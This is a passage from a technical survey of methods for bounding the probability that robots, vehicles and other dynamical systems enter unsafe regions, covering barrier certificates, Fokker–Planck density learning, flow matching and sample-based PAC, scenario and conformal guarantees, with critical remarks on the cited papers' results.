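Treating the steps as independent makes no sense for a continuous path, because dividing the path into more steps pushes the estimated probability of entering the unsafe region towards 1. In simulations, this happened even for very small robots, while the other two assumptions gave similar results. The noise-free systems in this report resemble the pillar case, since all their uncertainty is fixed at the start.

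Paiola and colleagues also propose a fast approximation that needs no waypoints. It integrates the probability density of the obstacle's position along the path and multiplies the result by the width of the strip that the robot and obstacle together would cover. In 30 test cases, its largest error was 0.29, about the same as for a sum over 50 waypoints. All 30 cases took 13 milliseconds in total, compared with 29 seconds for simulation. But when they used the approximation to choose paths around obstacles, it always underestimated the true risk, so it can't serve as a safe upper limit.

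### Covering the time between steps

Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, close the gaps between time steps by computing the risk over whole intervals. Their planner is for a car whose own motion has bounded errors, among other vehicles whose positions are uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Before the drive, compute a zonotope for each short interval that contains every place the car could occupy during it.
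2. Enlarge the zonotope by the size of the other vehicle, which can then be treated as a point.
3. Cover the enlarged shape with small triangles.
4. On each triangle, replace the density of the other vehicle's position with a quadratic function that is never lower, and integrate it exactly.
5. Add up the results over all triangles, intervals and vehicles, and accept the route only if the total is below a chosen limit.

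The last step is still a union bound, so a vehicle that could be in the way for several intervals counts several times.

In 3,000 random tests with Gaussian distributions, the calculation for a single interval was accurate and differed from a million-sample estimate by 0.007 on average. A bound that used only the mean and variance had an average error of 0.18. These tests did not measure the overcounting across intervals.

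In 10,000 simulated one-kilometre highway drives with a 5% risk limit, the car finished in 80.3% of them, stopped safely in 18.9% and crashed in 0.8%. A worst-case planner never crashed but finished only 61% of the drives. A planner that checked only separate instants crashed in 74.4% of the drives, but it also had no emergency stop, so the gaps between its checks were not the only cause.

The 5% limit applies to each plan, and the car makes a new plan every few seconds. Ten plans that each carried an independent 5% risk would together carry a risk of about 40%. Liu and colleagues' argument supports the limit only for each plan separately, although they present it as holding "for all time".

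### Removing probability at the first entry

Another way to count each run once is to change the dynamics so that a run stops moving when it first enters the unsafe set. The probability that the changed system is in the set at time T then equals the probability that the original system enters it by time T. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) relies on the same equivalence between a system and its stopped version.

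Freezing causes a problem for densities, because the probability piles up on the boundary of the unsafe set, which has no volume. A sink avoids this by removing the probability instead, much as Chen and colleagues do for runs that leave the system. If the sink removes density at a rate k inside the unsafe set, then along a run there

dρ/dt = −(∇·f)ρ − kρ.

A run that spends τ seconds in the unsafe set keeps a fraction exp(−kτ) of its probability. The total probability lost by time T estimates the chance of ever entering. With k = 50 per second, the runs that stay for 20 steps of 0.02 seconds lose practically everything, so the total lost is 0.01, which is the correct chance. A run that stays for only 0.01 seconds loses just 39%. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and a larger k brings it closer to the true chance.

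However, a network trained with a sink would work for only one arrangement of obstacles, because the unsafe set becomes part of the equation.

### Measuring the time spent in each region

An occupation measure gives the average time that runs spend in each region of state space. In the 20-step example, 1% of runs spend 0.4 seconds in the unsafe set, so the occupation measure of that set is 0.004 seconds. Multiplying the union bound, 0.20, by the step length, 0.02 seconds, gives the same figure. Adding up the risks at separate times therefore measures how long the system is unsafe on average, not how likely it is to become unsafe.

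Occupation measures lead to a form of the Liouville equation that contains no density. Take any smooth function v(x, t). Along one run, its rate of change is ∂v/∂t + f·∇v. Integrating this from the start of the run to its end and averaging over all runs gives

average of v at the end = average of v at the start + ∫ (∂v/∂t + f·∇v) dμ,

where μ is the occupation measure. The equation holds even if the probability gathers on a curve, where no ordinary density exists. It also allows each run to end at a different time, such as its first entry into the unsafe set.

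### A function that bounds the risk

The integral equation gives an upper bound on the chance of ever entering, without simulating a single run. Suppose someone finds a function v such that, throughout the region and period of interest:

- v is never negative,
- v is at least 1 on the unsafe set,
- v never increases along a trajectory, so ∂v/∂t + f·∇v ≤ 0.

End each run at its first entry or at time T, whichever comes first. At the end, v is at least 1 for the runs that entered and at least 0 for the others, so its average is at least the probability of entering. Since v never increases, its average at the start is at least as large. Therefore

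P(ever unsafe by time T) ≤ average of v(x₀, 0) over the starting states.

This bound neither counts a run twice nor misses an entry between time steps.

A function of this kind is called a barrier certificate and is traditionally used for worst-case proofs. If v is below 1 at every allowed start, no noise-free run can become unsafe, because v would have to rise to 1 on the way. When only some starts have v below 1, the same reasoning improves the bound, and the chance of ever being unsafe is at most the probability of starting where v is 1 or more.

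Take the system dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x²), with starts between −0.5 and 0.5. Runs move away from zero, towards 1 or −1. Let the unsafe set be [0.5, 1] and the period run from t = 0 to t = 1. One function that works is

v(x, t) = 4·exp(1 − t)·x².

The function v is never negative, and it is at least 4 · 0.25 = 1 where x is at least 0.5. Its rate of change along a trajectory is −x²v, which is never positive. The risk is therefore at most 4e times the average of x₀², where e is about 2.718. If that average is 0.05, the bound is 0.54.

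This system has an exact solution, so we can check the bound. A run becomes unsafe by t = 1 if and only if it starts at 0.331 or above. For the starting density 1.5 − 6x², whose average of x₀² is 0.05, the true risk is 0.076. The probability that v is at least 1 at the start, which happens when the run starts more than 0.303 from zero, is 0.20. This is a much tighter bound than 0.54, but it requires the whole starting distribution rather than one average.

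### Searching for the function by computer

With several state variables, guessing v is impractical, so researchers use software to search for a polynomial v. Each of the three conditions requires an expression to be nonnegative over a region, which is very hard to check in general. Sum-of-squares programming instead requires that the expression can be written as a sum of squares, which is easier to check and guarantees that it is nonnegative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Finding such a decomposition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve. To prove that a polynomial is nonnegative wherever g(x) ≥ 0, the software subtracts g times a sum of squares from it and shows that what remains is also a sum of squares.

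The software sets the coefficients of v to make the bound as low as possible. The dynamics have to be polynomial, so a neural-network controller must first be approximated with polynomials.

In *Unsafe Probabilities and Risk Contours for Stochastic Processes using Convex Optimization*, Miller, Tacchi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to systems with random forces, where v has to be nonincreasing only on average. They proved that, under mild conditions, the bounds converge to the true probability as the degree of v rises. The table shows their bounds for three systems, each with a single known starting point.

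| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 | Degree 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damped oscillator, 2 variables | 1 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Two floating platforms, 4 variables | 1 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Discrete-time system, 2 variables | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

The oscillator's bound was still falling at degree 12, so its true risk may be well below 0.37. The results also depend on which starting points the software minimizes the bound for. For the discrete-time system, the bound at the same starting point was 0.49 when the software minimized the average of v over a square of starting points. A map of risk across many starting points can therefore be very loose at any one of them.

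The calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. According to a formula from Miller and colleagues, the largest matrix at degree 12 has at least 462 rows for four state variables and 38,760 for thirteen, the number in the F-16 model. The larger matrix would have at least 1.5 billion entries.

The same framework also covers moving obstacles. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) found that time-varying certificates gave tighter bounds than earlier methods.

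### When only a few averages of the starting distribution are known

Engineers may know the mean and variance of the starting state but not its distribution. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, by Loureiro and Cunis, bounds the risk for every starting distribution that matches the known moments (averages of the variables, their squares and their products). The software looks for a second polynomial that is at least v(x, 0) at every allowed start and contains only terms whose averages are known. The average of this polynomial can then be calculated, and the risk is no higher than that. The earlier bound of 0.54, from the function 4·exp(1 − t)·x², also required only the average of x₀².

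The worked example above comes from their paper. Given a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.05, their software lowered the bound to about 0.31. They compared this with an estimate of 0.0794 from 10,000 simulated runs, with starting states drawn from the density 1.5 − 6x². The comparison doesn't show whether 0.31 is tight, because another starting distribution with the same mean and mean square could have a higher chance of entering the unsafe region.

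By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean 0 and variance s² is at least a with probability at most s²/(s² + a²). The probability that the start is at least 0.331 is therefore at most 0.314. A distribution with 31.4% of its starts at 0.331 and the rest at −0.151 reaches this limit, so the software's bound is essentially exact.

Loureiro and Cunis aim to find the probability that the system is in the unsafe set at the single worst time, but their certificate covers entry at any time, because each run may end at a different time. The two probabilities are equal in the one-dimensional example because a run that enters the unsafe set stays there.

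Their second example is an uncontrolled object in orbit, with four state variables, passing near a satellite over 500 seconds. The bound on the chance of entering a region around the satellite settled at about 0.62 and took 51 seconds to compute on a laptop processor. For a region far from the expected path, the bound was still 0.52, which they think is probably far above the true value. For a moving region, the bound was about 0.72.

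The bound was sensitive to small errors in the moments. Allowing each moment to vary by 0.8% raised the bound from 0.62 to 0.91. One reason is that the variance is a small difference between two larger numbers, the mean square and the square of the mean. For the first position variable, errors of 0.8% in both can raise the variance by 46%.

We can learn little about real satellite collisions from these figures. In the paper's units, the unsafe region extends 700 kilometres from its centre in one direction and 300 in the other, and the starting position has a standard deviation of about 1,570 kilometres in one direction. Loureiro and Cunis also replaced the law of gravity with a quadratic approximation around the expected start, without bounding the error, so the certificate is valid only for the approximate orbit.

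### Certificates from data

For a black box, software has to build v from recorded data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys ways to do this. The main obstacle is that the third condition must also hold at states between the recorded ones.

For noisy systems, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier black-box methods require constants such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change. It avoids these constants by assuming that the dynamics are known and only the disturbance distribution is unknown. It uses sampled disturbances to bound, with high confidence, the chance of entering the unsafe region within a limited period. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the approach to unlimited time,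 again with known dynamics.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* assumes that neither the dynamics nor the disturbances are known. It takes a certificate learned from data, which may violate the third condition at some states, and tests it against the system's behaviour during operation. An alarm means that the observed motion no longer supports the certificate, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The monitor can detect a bad certificate, but it does not bound the risk before the system starts running.

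## How is the density learned when the system is noisy?

Gusts of wind, bumps in the road and motor jitter disturb a system throughout a run. With such process noise, a starting state has more than one possible future, so the Liouville equation does not apply. A density still exists and follows a similar equation, but computing it requires different methods.

### From Liouville to Fokker–Planck

The standard model of process noise adds a small random kick at every instant:

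dx = f(x) dt + σ dw.

Over a short time h, the state moves by f(x)·h plus a random amount from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ²h. Kicks to the left and right are equally likely, but more runs leave a crowded place than arrive from its emptier surroundings. The noise therefore moves probability from dense places to sparse ones, at the rate −(σ²/2)·∂ρ/∂x. Adding this flow to the conservation argument gives the Fokker–Planck equation, shown here for one state variable and constant σ:

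∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρf)/∂x + (σ²/2)·∂²ρ/∂x².

The last term is called diffusion. Without it, this is the Liouville equation.

The drift f = −x pulls every run towards zero. If the starts are uniform between 0 and 1 and there is no noise, the density reaches 148 after five seconds and keeps growing without limit. With σ = 0.2, the noise eventually spreads the runs out as fast as the pull gathers them, and the density settles into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.14 and a peak of 2.8.

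Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so every state is reachable and a worst-case check fails for any unsafe set. In the example, once the system settles, the probability that its state is above 0.5 is about 0.0002.

### Why one run is no longer enough

Without noise, the rate at which the density changes along a run depends only on the divergence and the density at the current state. Diffusion adds a term that depends on how the density curves around that state, and a single run gives no information about the density nearby.

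Noise also makes the growth factor G depend on the starting distribution as well as the dynamics. Suppose f = 0 and the noise adds 0.03 to the variance of the state. If the starting distribution is a bell curve with variance 0.01, the variance rises to 0.04 and the peak density halves. If the starting variance is 1, the peak falls by only 1.5%. The noise-free training method of Meng and colleagues would give G = 1 in both cases, because the divergence of f is zero.

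A network therefore has to learn either the density for one starting distribution or the distribution of next states from each current state. The second is reusable because one can average it over any starting distribution.

### Training on the equation, and bounding the error

*Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Fokker-Planck PDEs* (Kong, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) takes the first route. Its network takes a state and a time and outputs the density. The loss combines the network's error at time zero, where the density is known, with its squared residual in the Fokker–Planck equation at sampled states and times. Like DeepReach, this physics-informed network needs the equations but no simulated runs. The diffusion term contains second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the method uses smooth neurons. The exact division into polyhedral cells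 therefore no longer works, and the user has to integrate the density over the unsafe set another way.

The same equation also gives a way to estimate the network's error. Write D[ρ] = 0 for the Fokker–Planck equation, p for the true density and p̂ for the network's output. The error is e = p − p̂. Because D is linear,

D[e] = D[p] − D[p̂] = −D[p̂].

The right-hand side is the negative of the trained network's residual, which software can compute at any point. The starting error is also known, so a second network, ê, can learn the error the same way the first learned the density.

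The second network makes errors too. If its largest error at a given time is smaller than the largest value of |ê|, the error in the density at that time is everywhere less than twice the largest |ê|. For example, if |ê| never exceeds 0.03 and ê is off by less than 0.03, the density is off by less than 0.06.

This bound holds for every state in a chosen bounded region and every time in a bounded period, provided the condition on ê holds throughout. It also requires a smooth starting density and exact knowledge of f and the noise strength. Kong and colleagues give a formula for checking the condition without knowing the true density, but the formula needs bounds on three constants. The ratios they report for their tests compare the networks with reference densities, which a user would not normally have.

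A third network could in theory make the bound as tight as desired. But training one accurately enough is so difficult that the demonstration uses only a stand-in built from the exact solution of a one-variable system.

The tests covered a linear and a nonlinear system with one variable each, a pendulum and a chaotic oscillator with two each, and linear systems with three, seven and ten variables. The bound held in all of them and averaged 5% to 21% of the peak density. The linear systems are much easier than their dimension suggests, because their density stays Gaussian when the starting state and noise are Gaussian. The ten-variable density is then fully described by 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. Even there, the second network's error reached 83% of the allowed limit.

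A bound relative to the peak is also weak where it matters for safety. If the peak is 1 and the bound is 0.1, a state with an estimated density of 0.001 could have a true density anywhere from zero to 0.101. Integrating over many dimensions makes this worse. In the ten-variable test, the starting density had a peak of about 4.1, and 19% of that is 0.78 per unit volume. The region had a volume of 1,024, so the bound would be uninformative for any unsafe set that fills more than about 0.13% of it, because the possible error in the probability would exceed 1.

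Training the density network was 38 to 65 times as fast as simulation on the nonlinear systems. Including the error network reduced the speedup to between 6 and 14 times. The simulations also used 100 million runs each, far more than are needed for an accuracy of 10% or 20% in one or two dimensions.

### Transfer operators and the behaviour of AI agents

When the equations are unknown, the density has to be estimated from recorded motion. One approach relies on the map from the current density to the next one being linear, with or without noise. This map is called the Perron–Frobenius operator, a type of transfer operator.

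The simplest approximation is to divide the state space into cells and count how often runs move between them. Suppose there are two cells, one safe and one unsafe. Each second, 10% of the runs in the safe cell move to the unsafe one, and 20% of the runs in the unsafe cell move back. If all runs start in the safe cell, the unsafe share is 10% after one second and 17% after two, and it approaches one third. The calculation is easy, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

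*Predicting AI Agent Behavior through Approximation of the Perron-Frobenius Operator* (Zhang, Gadginmath and Pasqualetti, 2024) replaces the cells with neural networks. An AI agent here is any system that takes its inputs from a learned model. The method first estimates the density at each recorded moment with kernel density estimation. One network then learns a few fixed densities, five or ten in the paper's tests, and another learns how to weight them. The next density is the current density minus the plain average of the fixed densities, plus their weighted sum. The plain average is also the method's prediction of where the agents end up in the long run.

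The published constraints keep the weights nonnegative but do not make them sum to 1, so the total probability can drift. A single long-run density is also wrong for many systems. For example, runs of dx/dt = x − x³ go to 1 or −1 depending on where they start, so the share that ends at each depends on the starting distribution.

The tests were small:

- 1,000 simulated unicycle robots, with three state variables, that a diffusion-model controller steered to two targets over eight seconds.
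- 3,000 trajectories of a five-variable generative model trained to reproduce two bell-shaped clusters.
- The positions of pedestrians in one part of a public video dataset.

The introduction mentions large language models, but none of the tests involved one. For the generative model, the predicted long-run density matched the two clusters, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was well aligned with its intended task. "Aligned" here means that the samples landed where the designers had specified in advance. This is very different from predicting what an agent will do when nobody can specify the right outcome as a density.

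In the robot test, they trained on the first five seconds and predicted the last three. For most of those three seconds, their method's KL divergence was about a tenth of that for a rival based on Meng and colleagues' method, although the rival did better at first. As they describe it, the rival multiplies the density at a fixed place by a learned factor. The original method applies its factor along a moving trajectory, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the original would perform.

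Their formulation also assumes that the agents move without noise, and it gives no bound on the error. They found significantly larger prediction errors for the pedestrians, and attribute this to random behaviour and to people entering and leaving the scene.

### Propagating a learned distribution exactly

A normalizing flow is an invertible function g that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, such as a uniform distribution. The complicated density at x is the simple density at g(x) times |det J|, where J is the Jacobian of g. This is the same volume rule that gives the growth factor of a noise-free system. Training adjusts g to make the recorded data as probable as possible. If g also takes the current state as an input, it describes the distribution of the next state, including the noise.

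Predicting several steps ahead requires averaging over every possible current state:

ρₖ₊₁(x′) = ∫ p(x′ | x) ρₖ(x) dx.

For most learned models, this integral has no exact solution, so each step adds an approximation error. *Universal Learning of Stochastic Dynamics for Exact Belief Propagation* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2025) avoids this error by using polynomials, because products and integrals of polynomials are also polynomials. The method first maps each state variable to the range from 0 to 1. It then writes the polynomials in Bernstein form, in which nonnegative coefficients guarantee a nonnegative density.

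For example, let the current state u have density 2(1 − u), and let the learned density of the next state u′ given u be 2uu′ + 2(1 − u)(1 − u′), so that low states tend to stay low. Multiplying the two and integrating over u gives the density of the next state, 4/3 − (2/3)u′. The probability that the next state is above 0.9 is exactly 0.07. The new density is again a straight line, so the next step is no harder to compute than the first.

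The same approach could find the chance that the system is in an unsafe region at one or more time steps. If the safe region is a box, integrating only over that box at every step would exclude runs once they become unsafe. Amorese and Lahijanian compute only the probability at a given step.

They tested the method on two oscillators with two state variables each, using 10,000 recorded transitions and 1,000 starting states. A grid-based method was more accurate than the polynomials on a Van der Pol oscillator with added Gaussian noise. The polynomials did much better on the other oscillator, whose noise was not Gaussian and varied in size with the state. The grid method and the other methods compared rely on Gaussian models, which could not represent that noise however much data they had.

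The propagation is exact only for the learned model. If the model underestimates the chance of a dangerous transition, the method carries that error forward, and there is no bound on it. The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables. A full polynomial of degree 10 in each variable has 14,641 coefficients when it relates two current variables to two next ones, and about three trillion when it relates six to six.

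### Flow matching

Flow matching learns a velocity field that carries one distribution into the next. Rathod, Liò and Zhang (2026), in *SplineFlow*, describe how to apply it to recorded runs:

1. Take consecutive recorded states of one run and draw a path between them.
2. Pick a random time and a point on or near the path.
3. Adjust the network so that its velocity at that point matches the velocity of the path.

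Training therefore needs no simulation. Where paths cross, the network learns their average velocity. This still moves the whole distribution correctly, though individual runs may follow different routes. One can get a density by integrating the divergence of the learned velocity along its runs, as in the noise-free case.

This works for noisy systems because the Fokker–Planck equation can be rewritten as a Liouville equation with a different velocity:

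v = f − (σ²/2)·∇ln ρ.

The term ∇ln ρ is called the score and points towards denser places. Subtracting it pushes runs towards less dense places, which reproduces the spreading effect of noise. The rewritten system has the same density as the noisy one at every moment, but its runs follow different paths. In the example with f = −x, the velocity v is zero once the density has settled, so runs of the rewritten system stand still and only 0.02% of them are ever above 0.5. Runs of the noisy system keep wandering, and given enough time nearly all of them will cross 0.5. Using v could therefore greatly underestimate the chance of ever becoming unsafe.

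Rathod and colleagues train a second network to learn the score, then use it to recover f so that they can simulate realistic noisy runs. Their main innovation is to draw smooth curves through several recorded states, because straight lines between neighbouring states miss the path's curvature. Using curves reduced the mean squared error from 2.16 to 1.23 on a noisy version of the chaotic three-variable Lorenz system. It made little difference on a noisy exponential decay, which is nearly straight between observations. The method assumes that the noise has constant strength, and the theoretical error bounds cover only noise-free systems.

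*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* uses the idea to work out which parts of a spacecraft have failed. The network learned from 1,000 simulated trajectories with ten state variables and various faults in the reaction wheels and sensors. Given a new trajectory, the software looks for the faults that make it most probable. The final training method reduces to predicting a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with independent errors in each variable. This is much simpler than a general flow, and a single step cannot represent runs splitting into two groups.

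The method identified the right fault in 67% of 100 test trajectories, compared with 70% for an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator. Its false alarm rate was 3.67%, while the filter's was 31%. These results show that the learned distributions are useful for telling faults apart, but they don't measure how accurate the densities are. The accompanying theorem gives an upper limit on how far a fault can move the distribution, but guaranteeing detection would require a lower limit.

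### Learning the risk directly

If the only aim is to know the risk, a network can learn it without a density. Let F(x, T) be the probability that a run from x stays safe throughout the next T seconds. Wang and Nakahira (2023), in *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*, use the fact that F satisfies an equation of its own:

∂F/∂T = f·∂F/∂x + (σ²/2)·∂²F/∂x²,

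with F = 1 at safe states when T = 0, and F = 0 at the edge of the unsafe set. The condition at the edge counts a run as failed from its first entry, so F answers the question about the whole period.

Suppose a robot starts 1 metre from a cliff edge and only noise with σ = 1 moves it. If the robot could cross the edge and return, the probability that it would be past the edge after one second is 0.16. The probability that it reaches the edge at some point during that second is 0.32, exactly twice as high, because a run that reaches the edge is equally likely to finish on either side.

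Estimating F by simulation alone requires separate runs for each starting state, and many runs when failures are rare. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) notes that noise in these estimates also makes their gradients unreliable, which is a problem for controllers that use the gradient to steer away from danger. Wang and Nakahira therefore combine rough simulated estimates from part of the region with the equation's residual across the whole region.

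They tested this by predicting the chance of returning to safety in a system with one state variable, a steady drift and constant noise. The average error was 0.003, compared with 0.092 for a curve fitted to the simulated data alone. However, the formula they print as the exact answer is the density of the time at which a run first crosses the edge, not a probability. It is zero at the edge, where their condition requires 1. For the robot near the cliff, it would give 0.24 instead of 0.32. This may be only a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what the errors measure.

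They also prove a bound on the largest error in a bounded region, given the average residual, the average error on the boundary and a limit on how steep the functions are. They don't give values for the constants. The bound is proportional to the two averages, which seems too optimistic. If a spike in the error has a fixed slope, its width is proportional to its height, so on a one-dimensional boundary it raises the average in proportion to the square of its height. Cutting the average error by a factor of 100 might therefore cut the largest error only by a factor of 10.

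*Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (2026) extends the approach to systems that can jump suddenly and whose behavior depends on their past. A network trained on 800 two-variable systems predicted safety probabilities for 200 others with a relative error of about 1%.

With a black box, there is no equation to train on. In *Stochastic Reachability of Uncontrolled Systems via Probability Measures*, Sivaramakrishnan, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) instead simulate many runs from each of several thousand states, count how many stay in a target set, and train a network on the resulting fractions. The method works with any noise the simulator can produce.

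A two-variable test over three time steps used 10 million samples. With weak noise, the average error was 0.02, but the largest was 0.84. The true probability falls steeply near the edge of the target set, and the network smoothed out the drop. With stronger noise, the drop was gentler and the largest error was 0.31. Conventional dynamic programming computed the reference answer in 9 seconds, about half the time the network took.

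Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also tested their method on a tumbling satellite with seven state variables. The average error was 0.002 and the largest was 0.15, but all the starts had the same rotation speed and varied only over the surface of a sphere, so the test covered only two dimensions of the starting region. They also ran the method with up to 10,000 variables, using one sampled run per start, but measured only training time, not accuracy.

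To learn F directly, we have to choose the unsafe set before training. If an obstacle then moves, the network must be retrained with new data or a new boundary condition, whereas with a density network we only need to recompute an integral. The starting distribution can still change without retraining, because averaging F over the new distribution gives the new probability of staying safe. But F doesn't show where the runs are likely to be, so we can't use it to find the smallest region that holds 90% of them or to help a planner choose between routes past different obstacles.

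### What each method needs and what it has proved

| Method | Information needed | Most variables tested | Noise allowed | Error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues, density | Equations, no runs | 2 nonlinear, 10 linear | Gaussian | Every state in a region, if the second network is accurate enough |
| Zhang and colleagues, transfer operator | 1,000 to 3,000 runs in two tests | 5 | None in theory | None |
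| Amorese and Lahijanian, normalizing flow | 10,000 transitions, 1,000 starts | 2 | Any | None for learning error |
| Rathod and colleagues, flow matching | Recorded runs | 14 without noise; with noise, 3 in simulations and 10 in cell data | Gaussian, constant strength | Noise-free systems only |
| Wang and Nakahira, direct risk | Equations and simulated estimates | 1 | Gaussian, constant strength | Every state in a region, constants not given |
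| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, direct risk | Simulator, up to 10 million samples | 7, with starts varied in 2 dimensions | Any | None |

Both bounds that apply to noisy systems require the equations, so neither works for a true black box, though conformal methods can add a statistical guarantee to a learned prediction by checking it against fresh runs. The methods that learn from data accept more kinds of noise, but their accuracy is known only from tests on a few systems. The three-variable Lorenz system is the largest simulated nonlinear system with noise on which the predicted distribution from any of the density methods was compared with the true one. These tests fall well short of an F-16 model with thirteen variables and random gusts.

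## What can sampled runs alone guarantee about a black box?

Anyone who can run a system can put an upper bound on how often its runs will end outside a given set, without knowing its equations or learning a density. The method is the same for a thirteen-variable F-16 in random gusts as for a system with one variable. But the bound doesn't cover how far outside the set the runs end, and it holds only for the distribution of starting states that the engineer sampled.

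### Two probabilities

The violation probability of an estimated reachable set is the chance that a new run ends outside it. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a black box. Sampled runs provide evidence about it, but a sample can be unrepresentative, so the guarantee needs one probability for future runs and another for the sample:

P(violation probability > ε) ≤ β.

This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee with confidence 1 − β. For example, if ε is 0.01 and β is one in a billion, there is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing a sample for which the violation probability exceeds 1%.

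### Testing a fixed set on fresh runs

The holdout method takes a set from any source, leaves it unchanged, and counts how many fresh runs end outside it. In the simplest case, none do. If the violation probability, the chance that a run ends outside the set, were above 1%, each run would end inside with a probability below 0.99, and N independent runs would all end inside with a probability below 0.99ᴺ. For N = 2,062, this is just under one in a billion. So if 2,062 fresh runs all end inside, the engineer can conclude that the violation probability is at most 1%, with confidence 1 minus one in a billion.

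The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables. High confidence also adds relatively few runs. Lowering the confidence to 95% would reduce the number only to 299, whereas lowering ε to 0.1% would raise it to 20,713.

If k of M runs end outside, the calculation uses the binomial distribution. For a violation probability e, the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is

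Σ C(M, i) · eⁱ · (1 − e)ᴹ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of M. The bound is the largest e for which this chance is at least β. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, applied this to a reach tube, which consists of one set for each of a series of times. In their test on a two-variable linear system, 138 of 1,500 runs left the tube at some point. That is 9.2% of the runs, and the bound was 14.4% with β at one in a billion.

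A run counted as a violation if it was outside the tube at any recorded time. The result therefore covers all the recorded times together and counts each run at most once, whereas adding up the risks at separate times can count the same run repeatedly. An engineer can also count failures directly, without estimating a set. If none of 2,062 runs hits an obstacle, the collision probability is below 1% with the same confidence.

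The test runs must be independent of each other and of the set. Ten flights on one windy afternoon share the same weather, so they provide less evidence than ten independent flights. Testing the set on the runs that produced it can be much worse. If someone built the set by drawing a tiny ball around each of 1,000 final states, all 1,000 runs would end inside the set, but almost every new run would end outside it.

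### Fitting the smallest set around the runs

Scenario optimisation uses the same sampled runs to build the set and to derive its guarantee. The user chooses a type of simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and software finds the smallest one that contains every run.

Suppose we want an upper limit on a single number, such as a car's final speed, and use the highest value in N runs. The next run is as likely as any other to be the highest of the N + 1, so it exceeds the limit with probability 1/(N + 1), averaged over samples. An interval has two ends, each set by one run, so the average probability of falling outside it is 2/(N + 1). For a convex problem in which d numbers describe the shape, at most d runs determine it, and removing any other run would leave it unchanged. The average violation probability is then at most d/(N + 1). The user can also discard outliers to get a smaller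 set. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give a bound of (d + r)/(N + 1) for a procedure that discards r runs in this way.

For a PAC guarantee, Devonport and Arcak, in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (2020), use the sample size

N ≥ (1.58/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

With n state variables, d is 2n for a box and n(n + 3)/2 for an ellipsoid of any orientation, so the number of runs grows with the dimension, but not exponentially. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the F-16's thirteen variables would require 1,479 runs for a box and 3,947 for an ellipsoid. Testing an existing set to the same standard takes 405 runs if none end outside it.

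Devonport and Arcak tried the method on a simulated leg brace that helps a person stand up from a chair. The model has six state variables, and the user's weight was uncertain by 5%. The formula required 1,510 runs for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one with its axes parallel to the coordinate axes. They then checked the ellipsoids at three moments with 46,052 more runs. The ellipsoids contained 99.3% to 99.8% of these new runs, above the guaranteed 95%.

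More flexible shapes can follow the reachable set more closely, but the fitting problem is then often not convex, and d no longer limits the number of runs that determine the shape. The wait-and-judge method finds that number after the fit, by removing each run in turn and refitting the set. Dietrich, Devonport and their colleagues compared this method with splitting 3,000 runs between fitting and testing. The table shows some of their bounds for two simulated systems, a chaotic Duffing oscillator with two state variables and a quadrotor with six.

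| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Bound, Duffing oscillator | Bound, quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |

A set fitted to ten runs is too small, so many test runs end outside it. Ten test runs are too few to prove much, even if all of them stay inside. Using all 3,000 runs for fitting, wait-and-judge gave bounds of 0.035 and 0.051 in the two cases. It took 22 minutes and 5.5 hours, while the holdout method took less than a minute in each case. The researchers tried nine splits, and picking the best one afterwards raises the chance of error ninefold. With β at one in a billion, that is still only nine in a billion.

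### Resizing a set with calibration scores

Conformal prediction starts from an existing set or prediction and adjusts its size:

1. Choose a score that measures how far a run is from what the model predicted, such as the distance between the predicted and actual final states.
2. Compute the scores of K fresh runs, called the calibration runs.
3. Choose an error rate α, and find the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
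4. Use this score as the threshold. The new set contains every state with a score no higher than that.

With 999 calibration runs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of being among the top ten and exceeding the threshold. This reasoning works even if the model is poor, although a poor model leads to a large set. (Researchers also use the method to correct a surrogate's predictions.)

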